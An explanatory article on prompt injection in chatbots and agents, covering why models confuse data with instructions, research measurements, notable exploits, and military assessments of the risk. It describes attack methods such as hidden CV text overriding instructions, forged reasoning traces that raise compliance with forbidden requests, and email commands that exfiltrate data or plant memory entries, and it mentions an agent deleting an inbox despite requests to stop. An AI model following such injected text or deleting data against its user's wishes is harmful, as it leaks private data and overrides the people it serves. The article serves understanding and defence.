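# Prompt injection in AI chatbots, and how military analysts have assessed the risk of disruption

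## Why a chatbot can mistake hostile text for its user's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program trained on text that produces its answer one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them, although neither the software's operator nor its user wanted that. The weakness affects chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and also agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send email, run code or change files. Researchers have known about it since 2022, and no company has eliminated it. Armed forces now use the same commercial products. In November 2025, Defense News reported warnings from current and former military officers that adversaries would use prompt injection to steal files, bias decisions and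 spread falsehoods.

### One string of text

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, the user sees a conversation with separate turns, but the model receives a single string of text that the chatbot's software assembles. The string starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt, which users normally never see), followed by the earlier conversation, the new request, and the text of the page that the software has just fetched. The software splits this string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the string, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that the model has only this string and its trained weights to go on. If a turn is deleted from the string, the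 model has no record of it.

Developers use special markers to separate their instructions, the user's turn, the model's own reasoning, and text that a tool has brought back from outside. The practice began as a formatting trick. In 2020 people using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts because the model might otherwise continue a question with another question. With ChatGPT, the provider's software began inserting the markers. Providers also neutralise any copy of a marker that a user types, so an attacker usually cannot forge the marker itself.

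Delimiters and role markers separate the parts of a chatbot's input, but nothing enforces that separation. A marker is one more token in the string, and the model has only learned from examples to treat what follows it in a certain way. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that because the model processes the assembled context as text, carefully written content can weaken or bypass these markers.

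The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "send" gets the same vector in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Later steps update each position in the text by mixing in a weighted sum of information from other positions, both trusted and untrusted. Whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool depends on the resulting mixture.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) turn this observation into an impossibility proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They prove that no mechanism working entirely inside the shared computation can guarantee that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool depend on what untrusted text means, and never on irrelevant differences in how it is encoded. One step of the proof concerns an ideal observer who tries to tell, from the model's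 internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the observer's lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of internal representations. TV runs from 0 when the sets are identical to 1 when they do not overlap, so any overlap leaves some error.

The proof rules out a perfect guarantee but does not show how often attacks succeed. With a TV of 0.9999, the observer would err once in 20,000 tries. Many businesses would accept that rate, but it might not deter a determined attacker who can automate attempts. For the model's deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. They also name designs to which the theorem does not apply: separate processing paths for trusted and untrusted text, hard rules about which positions may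 influence which, and ordinary software outside the model that decides whether a tool may run. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a related experiment that rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that a word in a document no longer has the same numbers as that word in an instruction. The altered models separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

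On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by its technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C. The central example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as material to judge, but the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's hidden text in the same string, and may act on the candidate's.

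Many security professionals recognise this pattern, or think they do, from SQL injection. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's input straight into an SQL command. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then a command into the username box, the quotation mark can end the username early and the database can run the rest. The visitor can then read or delete a whole table of customer records.

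Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's input fills the blank, so the input can only be a value. The database may store a username that looks like a destructive command, but it will never run it. SQL injection was behind breaches at Sony Pictures and LinkedIn in the 2010s, according to The Record, and is now rare on websites.

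A chatbot's developer can also leave a blank for the CV, but the model may still follow instructions in the text that fills it. SQL has a formal grammar, which a parser uses to tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. According to David C, a model contains no data or instructions, only the "next token". In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison wished for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data, and a reader replied that one OpenAI model already had both. Attacks through the data slot still worked. In an April 2023 update to *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison wrote that a true equivalent of parameterised queries looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,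 on current designs.

David C therefore recommends comparing prompt injection to a "confused deputy" instead. Security engineers use this term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The candidate has no power to approve a CV, but the hidden line can get the recruiter's system to approve it. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check whom it is acting for. A language model cannot reliably make that check, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose operators can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot remove the flaw.

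*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) defends the older comparison with SQL injection. It argues that engineers beat SQL injection by changing the architecture, after years of trying to clean up inputs, and that prompt injection probably needs a similar change, perhaps a formally separate channel for data. Supporters and critics of the comparison both expect little from filters that look for bad phrases, and David C's pessimism is explicitly about current models. They disagree about whether anyone will build a useful model with a real boundary between instructions and data. Pant and colleagues cite as a precedent the buffer overflow, another flaw in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. Researchers described it in the 1970s, and containing it took roughly three decades of layered partial defences.

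### How badly models tell sources apart

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first measure of how well a model keeps the two apart. The test hides a small, harmless question in a piece of text. For example, a model might have to judge whether a paragraph about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative, while the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the answer includes "murder", the model has followed an instruction in the text it was supposed to assess. The researchers ran 9,160 such items twice, once with the hidden question among the instructions and once in the data. Of the items where the model answered the question when it was among the instructions, the score is the percentage where it left the question unanswered in the data, so a perfect score is 100%.

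Nine models scored between 13% and 73%. Larger models did not do better, and GPT-4 scored 21% where the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, possibly because a more capable model can more easily carry out both the assigned task and the stray instruction. These scores are somewhat harsh, because the test put the data in the user's turn and developers train models to obey users. When the researchers told each model explicitly which block to obey, GPT-4's score rose to 95%, although it had helped to write the test and still failed on hundreds of items. The average for the seven open models rose only from 38% to 53%. All nine models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The test method remains useful, as does the finding that models obeyed stray text even when no attacker was trying to make them.

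In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ye and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why the markers fail. They wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every copy, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to real conversations. In one chat about gardening, the classifier identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with a score of 85%. The score was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers.

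The internal signal that should have followed the label followed the writing style instead. This result held across four models, with 200 conversations per model. Text written like a user's message but placed inside tool-output markers still registered as 76–88% "user" and at most 20% "tool". This matters because an instruction planted in a web page arrives as tool output but reads like a user's request.

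The classifier's reading also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They introduced the command in 212 different ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time where the classifier's reading of the command as user text was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

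The same team also wrote text that imitated a model's private reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was acceptable, then added that text to the request. Models that had refused nearly all such requests now complied more often. The attack succeeded in between 17% and 52% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5 family and in more than 80% on three other OpenAI models. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the team reworded the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

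The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think* described this paper to journalists in July 2026. The newsletter mentions only open-source models, but the forged reasoning also worked on closed ones. An MIT Technology Review report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, went further than the evidence by presenting the researchers as arguing that full security is impossible. Ye and colleagues leave open the question of how design and training might produce a clean separation of roles. They applied their classifiers to four open models of modest size, and report that the newest closed models mostly resist the forged reasoning, apparently because those models have learned to treat anything that resembles it as untrusted.

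Misreading the source of an instruction may also be only part of the problem. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into stages. A model has to identify the relevant instructions and their sources, resolve conflicts in favour of the more privileged source, and then produce an answer that follows that decision. In tests on three reasoning models, the type of failure varied widely with the model, the task and the length of the text. A model can correctly state which source it should obey and then obey the other one. If that is common, better labels alone would not prevent it.

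### From a translation trick to indirect injection

The company Preamble says it found the flaw first. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the flaw in September, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, would instead follow an instruction in the sentence to write something else. Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, the next day, 12 September. On 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

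In Goodside's example, the attacker types the hostile text straight into the system, which is called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described a version with much wider reach, which they named indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no access to the conversation plants instructions in content that somebody else's chatbot will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. The hidden line in the CV is an example. In their demonstrations, web page text invisible to human visitors could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's code, and foresaw data theft, instructions that spread from inbox to inbox, and attacks that simply make a chatbot useless to its user.

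Some attacks fall between direct and indirect. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026. A link to the genuine Copilot site carried the attacker's text in its address, and one click placed that text in the victim's own prompt. The text arrived in the user's turn, as in a direct attack, but the user was the victim, not the attacker. Greshake and colleagues had already listed a similar method as a form of indirect injection, in which a user unwittingly copies text from a hostile page and pastes it into a chatbot. Reading role markers perfectly would not protect a model from either attack, because the text really is in the user's turn.

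### What prompt injection is not

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The usual harm is that the model reveals something it should not. Usage varies. The US standards agency NIST classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection in its 2024 taxonomy, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*. Under Willison's own test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The forged reasoning can be either. If a user types it to get a drug recipe, it is a jailbreak, although Ye and colleagues count it as prompt injection because it impersonates a more privileged source. If an attacker hides it in a web page to make someone's agent leak a file, it is an indirect injection by any definition.

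In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data used to train a model, which alters the model itself. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works through the text it reads during use, so it requires far less skill and no access to the training process. Long-term memory blurs this distinction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's stored notes and influence an unrelated session weeks later. To the user, this would look much like a poisoned model, but it is still prompt injection because the model's weights have not changed and deleting the note would remove the problem.

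Agents can also go wrong without any outside text. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude has a known tendency to generate text that reads like a user's command and then treat it as one in later turns. An agent that does this can in effect approve its own actions, even though no one has attacked it. Zverev and colleagues give a case that is harder to classify. A model running an email program had been told to summarise messages and never act on requests in them. A colleague's friendly note about a team-building event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it. As in an injection, an outsider's words triggered an action the user had not requested, but the colleague was writing to a person and meant no harm. An investigator who saw only the logs might struggle to tell this kind of accident from an attack.

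### A weakness common to all companies, and worse with tools

Zverev and colleagues found the flaw in models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for keeping instructions apart from data. The companies train their models differently, but all of them sell the ability to follow requests made in ordinary language. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) identifies that ability as the source of the vulnerability, which makes the vulnerability hard to remove. OpenAI has acknowledged that it is unlikely ever to eliminate the attacks entirely, and Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* describes Anthropic and Google as taking a broadly similar approach. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*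 (2026), wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". More of the same training may not supply those advances. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Susceptibility still varies widely, from 17% to over 80% for a single attack on one company's models.

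The possible harm depends on the software around the model. On its own, a model can only produce text, so the worst outcome of the hidden line in the CV is a bad recommendation that a recruiter may catch. In an agent, the model can also produce text in a set format that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the tool and adds the result to the string, and the model predicts what comes next. A hostile sentence in that result can lead the model to produce another tool request, which the software also runs. If the recruiter's system had access to email, the candidate could use the hidden line to request the other applicants' files. David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For theft, Willison attributes the danger to a combination of three things: private data, exposure to untrusted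 content, and a way to send information out. An email assistant is useful because it can read a person's inbox and write email, and those same features give it all three.

An agent may also have permission for every step it takes. Reading a file and sending a message may each be allowed, but as Chu observes, the harm can lie entirely in the sequence, so it is hard to catch by checking any single action. An injection can also outlast the conversation in which it arrived if it is stored in the chatbot's memory. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware showed this with ChatGPT connected to services such as Gmail. An email could contain commands in white text on a white background, and when the user asked ChatGPT to read the message, the commands could make it send private data to an outside server or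 spread the commands to other inboxes. In another variant, the commands could add an entry to ChatGPT's memory to preserve the attacker's access. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

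## What military officers and defence analysts have warned of

*Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos*, by Aliya Sternstein in Defense News in November 2025, quotes four people with military posts or backgrounds. Only one, Liav Caspi, spoke mainly about prompt injection. The other three spoke mostly about hackers who use AI to break into ordinary computer systems. Prompt injection works on the victim's own AI system, so an organisation that runs no chatbot or agent cannot suffer it directly, whereas AI-assisted hacking threatens anyone with a network. The two dangers are easy to confuse because both involve AI and hostile states.

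### Who gave the warning, and on what grounds

Caspi served in the Israel Defense Forces' cyberwarfare unit and later co-founded Legit Security. Caspi told Sternstein that a chatbot is not smart enough to notice an injection, so an enemy can make it delete records or bias decisions in the organisation that uses it. "It's like having a spy in your ranks," Caspi said. If anything, the attack is easier than recruiting a spy, because the chatbot only has to read a comment that contains the injected instructions.

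Caspi's colleague Omer Mayraz had recently shown how that could happen. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes his attack on an assistant that explains and suggests code on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store their work. Mayraz put instructions for the assistant in hidden comments. The assistant then leaked access keys for Amazon's cloud and details of undisclosed software flaws from private files, and Mayraz could also influence the answers it gave to other users. The theft also relied on a second flaw, which let him bypass a browser rule that restricts which outside content a page may load. This was a researcher's demonstration on a tool for programmers, so Sternstein's description of it as a hole in "Microsoft's Copilot chatbot" makes it sound closer to ordinary office work than it was.

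Since nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, Caspi advised organisations to limit its impact by restricting what an assistant can reach. Sternstein's example was Ask Sage, a tool that lets Army users control which data commercial models can see. The Army has spent at least $11 million on it. Caspi compared an injected chatbot in that setup to an insider who cannot leave one room. Caspi does not work for the Army, but a security company stands to gain when customers worry about such flaws.

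Some leaks don't require prompt injection. *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’* (2025), a Politico Magazine interview with the former Pentagon cyber official Mieke Eoyang, raises the possibility of a disloyal employee using an AI tool to search through secrets. Lieutenant Colonel Clay Johnson, who teaches at the US Joint Forces Staff College, warned in Defense Daily that officers' own prompts could expose American strategic thinking.

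Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage and a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, told Sternstein that China uses offensive AI "like nobody else" and that Ask Sage had stopped all of the many attacks on it. The article gives no figures or incidents to support these claims, and his quoted remarks do not mention prompt injection. He also had the largest known financial interest of the four. On 10 November 2025, around the time the article appeared, the defence contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *BigBear.ai to acquire Ask Sage*. CyberScoop reported that Chaillan would join BigBear.ai as its technology chief.

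The fourth speaker, a military official who asked for anonymity, agreed that China does "appear" to be the most skilled at offensive AI, but said such judgements are open to doubt because AI translation and spoofing let states, activists and criminals pass themselves off as one another. The official, who speaks no Chinese, can now write programs in Chinese with ChatGPT's help. If so, Chinese text in an attacker's code is poor evidence that the attacker is Chinese, and Chaillan's claim needs other evidence.

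It is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Terry Kalka directs the Pentagon centre that exchanges information about cyberattacks with defence contractors. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that Kalka saw attacks growing in number and sophistication, perhaps because of AI. But Kalka did not think the centre could yet recognise an AI attack from a report it received. Chaillan may have had better information about attacks on one company, but published none of it.

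The article contains no official military position. Army Cyber Command told Sternstein that it could not answer questions because government funding had lapsed.

### The Virginia exercise

Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard and former Army cyber and information operations officer, expressed confidence in the Army's defensive AI but was worried about nuclear power plants and manufacturers, largely in poorer rural areas, that lack the Army's tools. He uses Ask Sage, although Defense News mentions no commercial interest. CSIAC's *Andre Slonopas*, a profile on a Defense Department website, describes him as a committed advocate for the "AI and energy revolution".

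The evidence came from a simulation that Sternstein dates to September 2025, in which the Guard and essential services such as power utilities practised defending networks against an AI attacker. Attackers normally encrypt their traffic to avoid detection, but the organisers left the AI's traffic unencrypted so that the human defenders, the "blue team", could see exactly what it was doing. The defenders watched it scan their networks, create fake usernames to get in and run instructions to defeat their systems. Slonopas said they were still "absolutely defeated" because humans cannot match the speed of AI.

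None of this tested prompt injection. Scanning a network and creating false accounts are conventional steps in a break-in, and nothing in Slonopas's account suggests that the defenders were running a chatbot the attacker could hijack. Slonopas mentioned prompt injection only as one of several methods an AI attacker might use, such as spoofing and brute force, and argued that speed would decide the outcome whichever method it chose.

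The exercise is suggestive evidence about speed, but it is poorly documented. It was probably Cyber Fortress 25, held in Virginia Beach from 2 to 17 August 2025. In the Guard's own account, *Cyber operators train for response, mitigation at Cyber Fortress 25*, published on 19 September, Puryear (2025) describes eight groups of defenders protecting a virtual copy of an electricity cooperative's network while a "red team" imitated a well-known group of state-sponsored hackers. Puryear mentions no AI attacker. *Cyber Fortress 2025*, a blog post by AWS, the Amazon division whose cloud hosted the exercise, names Slonopas as exercise lead and reports that participants "maintained energy operations during attacks", which is hard to reconcile with absolute defeat.

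AWS had a product to promote, and the AI attacker may have been a separate experiment alongside the main contest. Slonopas told AWS that the platform also supported data collection for later research. Sternstein may also have been describing a different event. None of the three accounts includes the AI system's name, the number of times it attacked, or a comparison with human attackers facing the same defenders. Without that comparison, weak defences might explain the defenders' loss as much as the attacker's speed does.

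Later reports make Slonopas's general point more plausible. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network without human help, though Booz Allen is a contractor that argues for more spending on AI offence and defence. Small Wars Journal (2026) blamed an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, on a combination of AI capability and persistent failures of local government. When Axios asked former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled attack, several also pointed to water and electricity.

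Slonopas concluded that defensive AI must become cheaper and easier to get. In Slonopas's example, a water utility pays $30,000 for a licence and one employee might then do the work of about 40, but Slonopas gave no measurements to support these figures. The former officials in Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack* likewise wanted defenders to adopt AI as quickly as their adversaries. But a defensive product that uses a language model to read emails or network logs will be reading text that attackers can write. Installing it would give a utility that had no chatbot a model that attackers could try to hijack, probably with broad access to the utility's network.

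### The warning as an argument

Sternstein's speakers did not set out a formal argument, but together their remarks amount to this one:

1. Most chatbots share the flaw.
2. No complete fix exists.
3. Armed forces and utilities increasingly rely on chatbots.
4. Hostile states have the skill and the motive to exploit the flaw.
5. Disruption through prompt injection is therefore likely.

The first two steps have the best support, some of it from companies that have reason to play the problem down. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it. Microsoft told Sternstein that its systems "remain resilient" and listed continuous testing, blocking and monitoring, which suggests it expects to keep finding holes. Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at the Pentagon's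 research agency DARPA, had raised a similar worry in October 2023, when he said that language models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He was describing work that bypassed the safety guardrails of models now long out of date, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection.

Defence analysts disagree about how new the problem is. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) calls AI in defence a fundamentally new attack surface that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed to handle. The attacks it discusses include inputs that exhaust a system's computing resources and backdoors hidden inside a model. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only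 more room for human error and miscalculation. Kunertova is right that prompt injection follows an old pattern, the confused deputy problem, but this version has no fix, so a military would be wrong to treat it as one more bug awaiting a patch.

The evidence for the third step covers only armed forces, which clearly rely on chatbots more and more. Ask Sage had more than 100,000 users in 16,000 government teams when BigBear.ai completed its purchase of the company, according to *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, to all its staff. Sternstein's article offers no such evidence for utilities, and Slonopas complained of nearly the opposite, that utilities have too little AI.

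The article offers weaker evidence for the fourth step than it seems to. Sternstein reports that hackers backed by China, Russia and other states already use Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot to create malware and fake personas, but hijacking someone else's chatbot takes different skills. Microsoft said in its annual threat report that adversaries were making more use of methods like prompt injection, and this is the article's only direct evidence on the point. Still, attackers may not need much skill, since an injection can be a sentence or two of plain English. It is harder to get that text to a model with access to data worth stealing.

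Armed forces may be more vulnerable to prompt injection than most organisations. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the malicious text could arrive in an email or in intercepted enemy communications. A business can tell its chatbot to ignore messages from strangers, but part of an intelligence service's job is to read what its enemies write. An enemy who suspects that a model is processing its messages can plant instructions in them.

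The fifth step does not follow from the other four alone. For an injection to cause harm, the text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, the surrounding software has to permit the harmful action, and people have to fail to notice in time to stop it. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A one-in-a-thousand chance becomes about 63% over a thousand attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one copy of a message will probably stop the rest, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, repetition makes it likely that some injection will eventually succeed somewhere. The article's speakers gave little evidence about how much harm one success would do.

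### What "chaos" would consist of

The word "chaos" appears only in the headline. The article describes four harms, which depend on different conditions and have different amounts of supporting evidence.

Theft has the most evidence behind it, since Mayraz showed it happening. Sternstein also mentions a flaw in Copilot that may have let attackers steal emails, which a researcher reported to Microsoft in October 2025.

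Caspi named deletion as a danger but gave no example. A model can delete data only if it has permission to change or remove files. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre describes a related accident in which an agent belonging to a safety researcher at Meta rapidly deleted the researcher's inbox and kept going despite requests to stop. No attacker was involved, but one who hijacked an agent with the same permissions could presumably cause the same damage on purpose.

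A prompt injection can bias a decision even if the AI system has no special permissions, because it only has to change the system's answer, as the hidden line in the CV sent to the recruiter does. Armed forces use similar systems for more serious decisions. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software already in operation that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and presents commanders with ranked courses of action. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover this software because a human still makes the final choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this presumption of human control is flawed. If a planted document makes the software omit an option, the commander cannot easily tell.

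False information from a hijacked chatbot can harm an organisation's staff if they believe a summary, or the public if the chatbot helps write what the organisation publishes. Calvin Nobles, a retired naval officer who is now a university dean, warned military public affairs officers in September 2025 that adversaries could influence their AI tools, according to UMGC (2025). Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026) extends the concern to civilian life, where attackers might use AI to manipulate information systems that people trust. There is little public evidence that prompt injection can do this on a large scale. Sternstein's example shows control over only one answer to one user. A researcher hid commands in a document about horses, and when a user asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to analyse the document, it replied "Trust No AI".

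Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, consider models that several allied countries train together while each keeps its own data at home. They list leaks of secrets, disruption, misinformation and free-riding, in which a partner uses the shared model without contributing its share. They also worry that attacks would erode trust between allies. If the shared model gave one country's secrets to another, the victim might not know whether to blame an outside enemy or the partner. This is a perspective paper, and it describes potential vulnerabilities rather than observed attacks.

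Restricting a chatbot's access, as Caspi recommended, should protect more against theft and deletion than against bias and falsehood, because a chatbot with restricted access can still mislead its users.

### A poor language for giving orders

The fullest military treatment of prompt injection is *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper by Jamie Freestone for the Australian Army Research Centre. Freestone argues that the weakness comes from ordinary language itself, and that better models will not remove it.

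Freestone starts from biology and defines communication as an attempt to control another's behaviour without force. Signals can be honest and clear when sender and receiver share the same interests, as bees from one hive do, but they tend to deceive when the two compete, as when a threatened cat arches its back to look bigger. Human language evolved among people who sometimes cooperated and sometimes competed, so it suits both honesty and deceit. It also leaves a great deal unsaid, and listeners work out from the situation who "she" is or what "those" are. Programming languages have neither feature, because their designers assumed full cooperation between programmer and machine. Each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs.

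Armies already know that ordinary language is a risky way to give orders. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where commanders issued vague orders that others misread. Over time armed forces added phonetic alphabets, fixed formats for orders and a rule that listeners repeat radio messages back. They have also tried, so far without success, to build a "battle management language" precise enough for both soldiers and machines, and they are now giving machines orders in everyday English.

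Freestone compares prompt injection to the old trick of broadcasting false commands on an enemy's radio network. Human listeners have some protection because they know who is likely to lie to them and that liars face punishment and disgrace. An AI agent accepts the same language without those defences, and an army cannot court-martial it. Freestone concludes that armies must assume these systems "will be compromised at some point".

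Given that assumption, Freestone recommends that the Army encourage the use of models for low-stakes work such as translation, summaries and searches of internal databases. It should not let agents issue orders, operate a user's computer or communicate with one another, and a person should approve any output that could lead to action outside the system. Freestone also recommends using models to help screen text for likely injections, but warns that this is no "silver bullet".

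Freestone's paper synthesises existing work and reports no experiments. Its central argument, about ambiguity, explains why an agent might book the wrong flight when "next Wednesday" could mean two dates, but it does not explain most prompt injections. An instruction to forward every file to an outside address is clear but comes from the wrong person. Fixed formats for the user's requests would not solve this problem, since the hostile text is usually in the document that the user asks about. Freestone's point about deception still holds, because a model that cannot distinguish trusted from untrusted sources is at risk however clear the instructions are.

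Tasks that seem low-stakes can also be risky. Summarising a document can expose a model to text written by an outsider, and searching an internal database gives it private data. A model that does both meets two of the three conditions Willison identified for data theft, and lacks only a way to send information out. Freestone says only that the "first-order effects" of such work have low consequences. Freestone's example of a tolerable task is sorting information into important and unimportant, because the worst an agent can do is bury something important or promote something trivial. But burying the wrong report could be disastrous for an army awaiting an attack.

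### Scharre's case for faster adoption

Scharre accepts much of this diagnosis but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The CNAS essay, published in March 2026, lists prompt injection among several ways to attack military AI. Enemies could also poison training data, plant backdoors, or leave false data in the environment "like cognitive land mines", without access to the system. In Foreign Policy, Scharre gives the example of an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a test track and tricked a Tesla into swerving towards oncoming traffic. The stickers misled the car about where the road went, without giving it any instructions. False data could therefore still mislead a model that was immune to prompt injection, so preventing prompt injection would address only some of Scharre's concerns.

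Scharre writes in Foreign Policy that robust defences do not yet exist, but that this is no reason to give up AI. Scharre argues that the United States should adopt AI faster, and speed up its methods for testing AI and assuring its reliability to match. In Scharre's view, slow procurement, bureaucracy and military cultures that resist change hold back adoption far more than ethical concerns do. Neither article presents new tests of prompt injection. Scharre's case rests on the judgement that a force that waits for secure models could fall behind one that learns to use insecure ones well.

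The strongest historical evidence in the CNAS essay is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were supervising it both times, but automation had left them with a poor understanding of what it was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion, and Scharre considers that loss of trust even more damaging than the shootings. A serious prompt injection could have a similar effect. If commanders responded by switching off a chatbot that thousands of staff used every day, the shutdown would disrupt far more work than the injection itself could.

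## The Pentagon's case for adopting AI quickly despite the risk

Scharre's preference for speed is also official American policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted it in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum he sent to senior leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He writes that staff must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

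### Why speed might be the safer choice

Hegseth mostly asserts this ranking of risks, but the memorandum contains the parts of an argument for it. The United States has more computing power and private capital than its rivals, along with two decades of data from combat operations, and these advantages are worth little if its forces don't use them. Forces also learn by using AI. Hegseth wants small teams to give operators tools, collect feedback within days and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt. A force that starts a year late therefore has a year's less experience of how its tools fail.

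The US Navy has since made the same trade-off in its strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy plans to measure how long it takes to turn new data into a military response. In a long war, the faster side would get through more rounds of learning. One Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. This is a single, probably favourable example, but a commander whose side had waited to adopt such a tool would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that had one.

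Delay can also harm security. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the Reprompt and ZombieAgent flaws after researchers reported them. An army that takes months to approve an update could keep running software with a publicly known flaw. Newer models can be harder to fool, as Ye and colleagues found in tests with forged reasoning, although GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5 in Zverev and colleagues' tests.

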